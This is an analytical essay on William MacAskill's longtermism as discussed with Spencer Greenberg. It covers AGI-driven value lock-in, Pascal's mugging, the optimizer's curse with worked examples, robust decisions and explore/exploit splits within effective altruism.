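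MacAskill first argues that our values could easily have been different. He imagines history running again a hundred times, up to today's level of technology. He thinks it more likely than not that at least 1% of people would still be enslaved in between ten and ninety of those histories. The range is so wide that his claim is effectively that abolition was neither inevitable nor a fluke. He also points to differences between countries today. In household surveys from the late 1990s, about 34% of Indians were vegetarian, compared with 3.6% of Brazilians. The data are old and not very reliable, but he thinks the difference is real and has deep historical roots.

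A period in which values are flexible can end. MacAskill's example is the Hundred Schools of Thought, an era of Chinese philosophy that began around the sixth century BC, in which Confucians, Mohists and others competed for influence. Confucianism eventually won. A Happier World, in a video based on the book, describes it as encouraging respect for parents and obedience to authority. By the time of the Song dynasty, well over a thousand years later, Chinese culture was much harder to change. MacAskill compares this to molten glass, which can take many shapes until it cools. He believes the whole world is now in a period when values are still flexible.

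Entrenched values have always changed eventually, because rulers die and their successors reinterpret what they left behind. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* calls death a "natural brake" on the persistence of values and power. AGI could remove that brake. MacAskill explains in the book, in a passage reproduced in the Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that AGI is software, so people can copy it exactly and move it to new hardware when the old machines wear out. An AGI could therefore last indefinitely without its values changing.

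For example, judges today interpret the American constitution and gradually change what it means in practice. If AI could reproduce the minds of Madison and Hamilton, the country could ask them what the constitution means and treat their answers as final. AGI systems could then enforce it indefinitely, with no new generation of judges or soldiers who might disagree.

MacAskill thought the chance of value lock-in was more than 10% this century and, if civilisation survives, more than 80% eventually. These figures include cases in which several value systems become permanent side by side.

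### Who should decide

Before the interview, Greenberg asked on social media for the strongest arguments against longtermism. One person found it terrifying that people today might dictate humanity's future, and wrote that our world would be messed up if people 500 years ago had been able to do that to us.

MacAskill agrees that it is terrifying, but considers it an argument for longtermism. Engineered diseases, a world war or AI could determine the future whether or not anyone intends it, so doing nothing also restricts what later generations can choose. He therefore thinks we should close off as few futures as possible and leave the decisions to people who are, he hopes, "far smarter and better than us".

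This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that leaving things alone is neutral, but it is less reassuring about who gets to act. Stopping others from imposing their values on the world could take a great deal of power, and the people who hold that power might use it to impose their own values. If lock-in is more than 80% likely in the end, keeping options open may only delay the point at which somebody's values become permanent. That delay could still be very valuable if people used it to work out what they should want.

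In the Crooked Timber blog post *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schliesser similarly objects that MacAskill and his movement have claimed the authority to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. Most of the book's historical examples of lasting lock-in come from conquest, and Schliesser thinks the lesson should be not to join "team lock-in" at all. That label is unfair to MacAskill's aim, since he wants to prevent premature lock-in and the book includes a section on building a "morally exploratory world". The complaint about consent is stronger, because MacAskill also wants to influence the values that guide the future.

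Schliesser also doubts that our age is especially malleable. MacAskill offers no measure of how flexible a society is, and elsewhere in the book he describes modern culture as increasingly homogeneous. A world with one dominant culture might still be changing fast. But Schliesser is right that the molten glass is a metaphor, and MacAskill would need much better evidence to show that values are easier to change now than they were in, say, 1800.

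A further objection is that technology doesn't naturally make people's values more alike. Writing, which MacAskill cites as an earlier technology that helped ideas last, also led to a great many new ones. Schliesser thinks he should have paid more attention to the institutions that prevent empires and sustain diversity, noting that the Hundred Schools flourished when China was divided among warring states. This is good advice for anyone trying to avoid lock-in, but it doesn't refute the argument. Unlike a book, an AGI could potentially enforce ideas by arresting people who depart from them. MacAskill has to show only that some group could use AGI this way, not that technology always makes values more alike.

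MacAskill relies on Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, in which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any goal for an extremely long time. They say such an institution could last for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. Schliesser's best objection is that it is utopian to expect the great powers to agree to this, particularly under the stress of climate change.

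Values could also become entrenched without agreement, if one country got far enough ahead in AI to conquer the others or if several each entrenched their own values at home. But rival blocs might go on fighting, spying on each other and competing for allies, any of which could destabilize a regime that was secure against its own citizens. The technical case that AGI could preserve a set of values is much stronger than the political case that somebody will be in a position to use it that way.

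### What MacAskill has argued since

In the 2022 endnote, MacAskill wrote that his uncertainty made him favour building up resources to use decades later over acting immediately, for example through AI policy work that would matter only if AGI came soon. He now works on preparing for AGI at Forethought, a research nonprofit concerned with the transition to a world with advanced AI. In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the host introduced him as a senior research fellow at Forethought.

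The change was already clear in March 2025, when MacAskill and Moorhouse published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They treat AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, the concentration of power and value lock-in as separate challenges. They argue that AI that speeds up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, forcing people to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another. That pace fits poorly with MacAskill's earlier optimism, which relied on society having time to react. His list of challenges now also includes digital beings that deserve moral consideration, which the book barely discusses.

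MacAskill has since greatly developed his interest in lock-in. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, he argues that preventing extinction isn't the only way to have permanent effects, which many people doubt. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists institutions enforced by AGI among the events that are "fairly likely to occur within our lifetimes" and would have extremely persistent effects. In 2022, he had put the chance of lock-in this century at more than 10%. "Fairly likely" sounds higher, but it also covers other events, so it doesn't show that he has raised his estimate.

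The series also compares the problem of failing to survive with the problem of surviving but ending up with a future far worse than it could have been. In an example from Forethought, humanity has a 99% chance of surviving, but if it does, its expected future is worth only 1% of the best achievable one. Making survival certain would add 1% of 1%, or 0.01% of the best possible value. Making the future as good as possible, while leaving the risk of extinction unchanged, would add 99% of 99%, or about 98%, which is almost 10,000 times as much.

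These numbers are illustrative, but MacAskill's real estimates in 2022 were not far from them. He put the expected value of civilisation's survival at less than 1% of the value of the best feasible future. If we use 1%, and count both AI takeover and the end of civilisation as total losses with a combined risk of 4%, the second problem is about 2,400 times as large as the first. Ord is much more hopeful about the future if we survive. He thinks that if we avoid catastrophe for a few centuries, we have about an even chance of getting close to the best possible future. If we value survival at 50% of the best future and use his risk estimate of one in six, the second problem is only about five times as large as the first.

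Nearly all of the difference therefore comes from how good each man expects an ordinary surviving civilisation to be, which is even harder to estimate than the chance of a pandemic. A problem can also be large without being solvable. MacAskill admitted in *What We Owe The Future* that it was often less clear how to improve the future than how to protect civilisation. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that nobody had a vision of how a society shared by humans and trillions of AI beings should work, and that although he was a moral philosopher, he had "no clue what that good society looks like".

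## How to choose what to do when the estimates are unreliable

The worry about tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, which MacAskill answered with his risk estimates, is called Pascal's mugging. In the thought experiment behind the name, an unarmed mugger promises you a fantastic reward if you hand over your wallet. You don't believe him, but if he keeps raising the reward, then even multiplied by the tiny probability you give his promise, it will eventually exceed the value of your wallet, and you would maximize expected value by handing it over.

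MacAskill told Clearer Thinking that he wouldn't promote longtermism if it depended on multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous payoffs. His example is one chance in a billion billion of reducing existential risk, with 10^60 future people at stake. If that were a chance of saving them all, its expected value would be 10^42 lives, more than any ordinary project could achieve. But he says anyone who accepts this reasoning should give even more weight to smaller chances of infinite value, and found seminaries to work out how to produce heaven on earth. Greenberg adds that we would also have to ask which religion is slightly more likely to be true.

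MacAskill doesn't claim to know where the reasoning fails. He says that researchers at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute have written several papers on the problem, and that every answer seems to have very unintuitive implications. He argues that longtermism doesn't need an answer, because a 20% chance of a third world war isn't tiny.

### One person's chance of making the difference

Greenberg agrees about the size of the risks, but thinks the problem comes back when an individual asks what they can do about them. He asks what probability a random effective altruist should put on stopping World War III.

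MacAskill thinks a committed group could probably reduce the risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. Suppose the group has 20,000 members who all contribute equally. Each member then lowers the risk by two percentage points divided by 20,000, or one in a million, which is a trillion times as large as one in a billion billion. If the war would kill a billion people, each member saves 1,000 lives in expectation.

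This gives the average contribution, but as MacAskill acknowledges, someone deciding whether to join needs to know what one more person would add. If the first thousand members do most of the useful work, the next recruit may add much less than the average. The calculation also depends on the group being able to cut the risk by a tenth, which MacAskill says it "probably" could, without giving evidence.

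MacAskill argues that people already act on much smaller chances. His example is wearing a seat belt to drive a mile, when the chance of dying is about one in 300 million. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, gives a US rate of one death per 75 million vehicle miles in 2022, the year of the interview, and one per 91 million in 2025. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025) gives one per 213 million for Britain in 2024. For people in cars, the British figure is one per 370 million. MacAskill's number is about right for a British driver but about a quarter of the 2022 American rate, though that rate includes pedestrians and motorcyclists.

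The exact figure doesn't matter much. If you value your life at $10 million, avoiding a one-in-300-million chance of death is worth about three cents, enough to justify two seconds of effort. A career spent trying to prevent a war takes vastly more effort, so it needs a much bigger expected benefit. Drivers also repeat the choice, so a risk of one in 300 million per mile adds up to one in 600 over 500,000 miles. Someone who spends their career on a one-in-a-million chance gets only one try. MacAskill replies by considering the group's combined chance. In the illustration, the 20,000 members together have a one-in-50 chance of preventing the war.

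His other example is joining a protest, which might have a one-in-a-million chance of changing a country's climate policy. Greenberg answers that most protests are useless. MacAskill then recalls a study that used the weather to measure what protests by the Tea Party, the American conservative movement, achieved. He jokes that the study has perhaps a one-in-three chance of replicating.

That study, *Do Political Protests Matter* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013), looked at the rallies of 15 April 2009, when between 440,000 and 810,000 people turned out across the country. It compared counties where it rained that day with counties that were about as likely to get rain but stayed dry. Rain cut attendance roughly in half. Comparing large rallies with small ones would have proved little, because conservative areas would have had more protesters and more Republican voters anyway.

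In the following year's elections to the House of Representatives, the Republican share of the vote was about 1.5 percentage points higher in the dry counties. If rain mattered only by keeping protesters at home, each extra protester brought in about 12 extra Republican votes. Sitting members of Congress from dry districts also moved to the right, casting about one more conservative vote out of 24 in 2010. (MacAskill remembered this as a shift among politicians elected afterwards.)

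Madestam and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the results by repeating the analysis with rainfall from 627 other April days, going back to 1980. About 9% of those days gave a larger effect on the vote share, in either direction. About 3% gave a larger effect for all the outcomes combined. Rain may also have mattered in other ways, since newspapers gave less coverage to rallies in wet areas.

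One successful movement doesn't show that most protests work, so Greenberg may still be right. But the study supports MacAskill's narrower point about individuals. Twelve votes will almost never decide a congressional race, but the stakes would be large if they did.

### Measured odds and guessed odds

Greenberg thinks the more basic difference between the examples is how we get the odds. We know the odds for seat belts because people have counted the deaths. Someone who claims a one-in-a-million chance of stopping World War III has a hunch and some numbers in a spreadsheet, "all made of bullshit". He would rather take a one-in-a-hundred chance of doing something smaller, if that number seemed reasonable. He wouldn't try to talk the other person out of their attempt, though.

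MacAskill distinguishes the problem of unreliable estimates from Pascal's mugging. A one-in-a-million probability isn't too small to act on, but the number might be made up, and he grants that this is a fair criticism of some longtermist work. He has more confidence in better defences against pandemics than in AI governance, and doesn't think it "insane at all" to choose the option with the lower but more reliable estimate. But he worries about making this a general rule. If we never acted on guesses, we would never do policy or politics around early-stage technologies, whose effects nobody can measure yet.

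In principle, a guess is good enough. Suppose you think your chance of preventing the war is equally likely to be one in 10,000, one in a million or one in 100 million. The average is about one in 30,000, so the project looks better than it would if you used only your middle guess. But nearly all of that average comes from the most optimistic possibility, so if you were wrong to give it a one-third weight, the average is badly wrong too. People also choose the projects with the most impressive estimates, which are more likely to be too high.

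### The optimizer's curse

MacAskill explains to Greenberg that if you compare ten projects using noisy estimates and choose the highest, you will probably be disappointed, because noise is likely to have inflated the winner's estimate. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

Suppose ten projects are each truly worth 10, and your estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5, so that about two-thirds of them fall between 5 and 15. None of the estimates is biased. But by Smith and Winkler's calculation, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces, the highest of ten will on average be 1.54 standard deviations too high. You therefore expect about 17.7 and get 10. The more projects you compare, the worse it gets:

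| Projects compared | Average of the highest estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 10 |
| 3 | 14.3 | 10 |
| 5 | 15.8 | 10 |
| 10 | 17.7 | 10 |

The curse is worst when the projects are identical. If one project is far better than the rest, it will usually rank first even without errors in its favor. The curse is also weaker when the estimates share the same errors. For example, if you overestimate how long humanity will last, you overrate both AI safety and pandemic prevention, which gives you no reason to prefer either. But that error does distort a comparison between those causes and helping people today.

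Smith and Winkler's remedy is to begin with a view of what such projects are usually worth, and then move only part of the way from there to the new estimate. In the simplest case, with normal distributions, the corrected estimate is

average + w × (estimate − average), where w = S² / (S² + N²).

S is the standard deviation of the projects' true values and N is the standard deviation of the error. In the example above, the true values don't vary, so S and w are zero and every estimate goes back to 10, as it should.

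Now suppose projects are worth 10 on average, but their true values differ, with a standard deviation of 5. A well-studied project has an estimate of 18 and an error of 2.5. Its w is 0.8, so the corrected estimate is 16.4. A speculative project has an estimate of 25 and an error of 10. Its w is only 0.2, so the corrected estimate is 13. The correction puts the well-studied project ahead, even though its original estimate was lower. If both projects had the same error, the correction would lower their estimates without changing their order.

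MacAskill raises a puzzle about correcting for imperfect reasoning. Suppose he calculates that one cause is ten times better than another, but cuts the ratio to five because he knows he reasons imperfectly. He made that adjustment imperfectly too, so should he cut the ratio again, and keep going forever? He thinks he should probably adjust only once, but doesn't explain why.

The first correction already uses both the estimate and what you know about its noise. If w is a half, an estimate of 18 becomes a best guess of 14. Repeating the correction would give 12, then 11, and continue to move towards 10 regardless of the evidence, because you would be counting the same average of 10 again each time. If you decide that your errors are larger than you thought, you should go back to 18 and correct it once with a smaller w.

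Knowing what average to start from is harder. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities should come from, and for longtermist projects there is often no good answer. A donor comparing health charities, whose estimates need the least correction, can look at what earlier charities achieved, but nobody has a record of how much each past attempt to prevent a third world war reduced the risk.

Greenberg agrees about the curse but says he usually gives up on these models earlier, when he notices a problem such as a false assumption in the third step. Once a model has more than about 15 variables, its output tends to look like random noise to him. In the formula, that means w is close to zero, so the calculation barely changes what you thought before. He doesn't think this applies to the basic argument for longtermism, because it is simple enough to keep in your head and examine.

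### Four ways to decide

Some people have told Greenberg that we should put everything into the option with the highest expected value, even if our methods are terrible and the numbers are guesses. This argument is hard to dismiss, because choosing anything else means choosing what you think is worse. Estimating expected value is also useful. MacAskill thinks most people do it far too little, and says he often becomes less excited about one of his own projects once he puts numbers on it. But anyone who follows the raw estimates is fully exposed to the optimizer's curse, and one bad assumption can misdirect their whole budget. Even with perfect estimates, the first million dollars spent on a cause may do more good than the hundredth, so the option that is best at first may not deserve all the money.

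MacAskill prefers to use calculations alongside rules of thumb. Someone choosing a career should try to estimate how much good they could do by earning money to give away, and compare that with journalism, research or policy. They should also ask where they would learn the most and what suits their strengths. A perfect reasoner wouldn't need such rules because it would have a precise probability for every way the world could go ("0.3729468", in his example), but people can't reason like that. Greenberg similarly thinks that using explicit probability calculations to choose restaurants would lead to worse dinners.

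This approach doesn't include a way to choose between the calculation and the rules of thumb when they disagree, so it is easy to follow whichever one supports what you already wanted to do. We trust rules of thumb because they have worked repeatedly, but that is a weaker reason to rely on them when trying to prevent something that has never happened than when choosing a restaurant or a career.

MacAskill also favours robust options, which look good across many possible futures and moral views, even if they are best in none. He credits the idea of robust decision-making to RAND, the American research organisation. His main example is reducing the risk of war between great powers, because such a war would be bad in almost any future, including ones we haven't imagined.

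Suppose a targeted project is worth 100 in one scenario, which has a 10% chance, and nothing otherwise, while a robust project is worth 8 in every scenario. The targeted project has the higher expected value, 10 to 8. But if your scenarios cover only half of what could happen, and the targeted project is useless in the other half, its expected value falls to 5. The robust project is still worth 8, provided it also works in the scenarios you missed.

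That is a big assumption, because even if peace is good in almost every future, a particular way of pursuing it may not be. Building more weapons, for example, might deter a war or provoke one.

Which option is most robust also depends on the minimum result you require. Ben-Haim describes a related method in which you set that minimum and choose the option that can fall furthest below its estimate, measured in multiples of its own error, and still meet it. The well-studied project from before has an estimate of 18 and an error of 2.5, while the speculative one has an estimate of 25 and an error of 10. If you need at least 10, the well-studied project can fall short of its estimate by 3.2 times its error, and the speculative one by only 1.5 times. If you need at least 17, the figures are 0.4 and 0.8, so the speculative project becomes the safer choice.

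The last approach is to keep options open and gather more information. MacAskill notes that people worried about existential risk used to consider nanotechnology the main danger but very few do now, so today's priorities could change too. He therefore wants more research, and a larger community of careful and altruistic people who can act on the results.

Information can be worth a lot. If one of two projects is worth 100 and the other nothing, choosing blindly is worth 50 on average. Research that uses up 20 and identifies the better project raises that to 80. If the research settles nothing, you are left with 30 on average. The danger you are studying may also arrive before you finish, and resources saved for later can disappear, as the movement learned when FTX collapsed.

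### How to divide the effort

MacAskill thinks effective altruism should put something like 75% of its effort into the causes it considers most important and 25% into "open, interesting exploration". He takes the idea from a problem in which you have a row of slot machines and don't know how much each one pays on average. If you always play the one that has paid best so far, you may never find a better one, but if you keep trying them all, you waste money on bad ones. The solution he has in mind, which Greenberg identifies as the epsilon-greedy strategy, is to choose a machine at random a fixed fraction of the time, called epsilon, and otherwise play the one that seems best.

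With ten machines, 1,000 plays and an epsilon of 25%, you would make 250 random plays, or about 25 on each machine. That is often enough to correct a bad first impression. But a slot machine pays out immediately, while longtermists never see the results that matter most to them. By exploring, they can find new arguments or learn that a project is easier than expected, but they can't directly observe which cause does the most good. The analogy supports doing some exploration, but it doesn't show that 25% is the right amount.

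Greenberg would rather let the division emerge from individual decisions, with each person looking for work that they believe does a lot of good, that they enjoy and that they are good at. If MacAskill argues for 75% and someone equally smart argues for 25%, Greenberg doesn't know how to settle it. He thinks many philosophical questions may be too hard for humans, so he wants some people working on the far future, others on suffering today, and others on different approaches.

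He also warns about effective altruists who try to do the single most important thing but change their minds about what it is every six months. They accomplish nothing, because it may take a year to become useful in a field. This is a good reason for individuals to stick with something, but it doesn't count against MacAskill's split, because a movement can divide its effort 75/25 while each member stays in one field for decades.

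The two proposals are closer than they sound. MacAskill doesn't want anyone to run the movement like a company, let alone a totalitarian state. He would argue for his split in public and leave people to decide for themselves. The remaining difference is whether people should consider the movement's overall balance when they choose. Doing so means relying on a shared judgment about what matters most, which Greenberg distrusts. But if people ignore the balance, popular causes may attract too many of them and important but dull causes too few, and Greenberg doesn't say what would correct this.

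MacAskill's own career gives Greenberg some support. In 2009 he worked on starting Giving What We Can rather than committing fully to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied existential risk. He thinks this was a good decision even on longtermist grounds, because doing extremely well in another area can help your ultimate aim more than doing mediocre work on it directly. If a tenth of the benefit carries over, the indirect route is better if you would be more than ten times as successful at it.

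For the same reason, he doubts claims that one charity is 10 billion times as effective as another because it targets the long term. If ordinary charity's effects on the far future, good or bad, are even a thousandth as large as those of the targeted work, the ratio can't exceed 1,000. Giving What We Can is a favorable example, though, because it succeeded. Many people who started a charity hoping for indirect benefits must have achieved neither the charity's aim nor those benefits.

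MacAskill and Greenberg both think that people should make rough calculations without obeying them blindly, that some people should specialise completely in the far future, and that the movement should keep exploring. They also agree that we are deeply ignorant about the philosophy. Greenberg sees this ignorance as a reason to let people follow their own conclusions. MacAskill thinks it makes it more valuable to do research and keep humanity's options open, and he would rather people worked on those than on whatever excites them.
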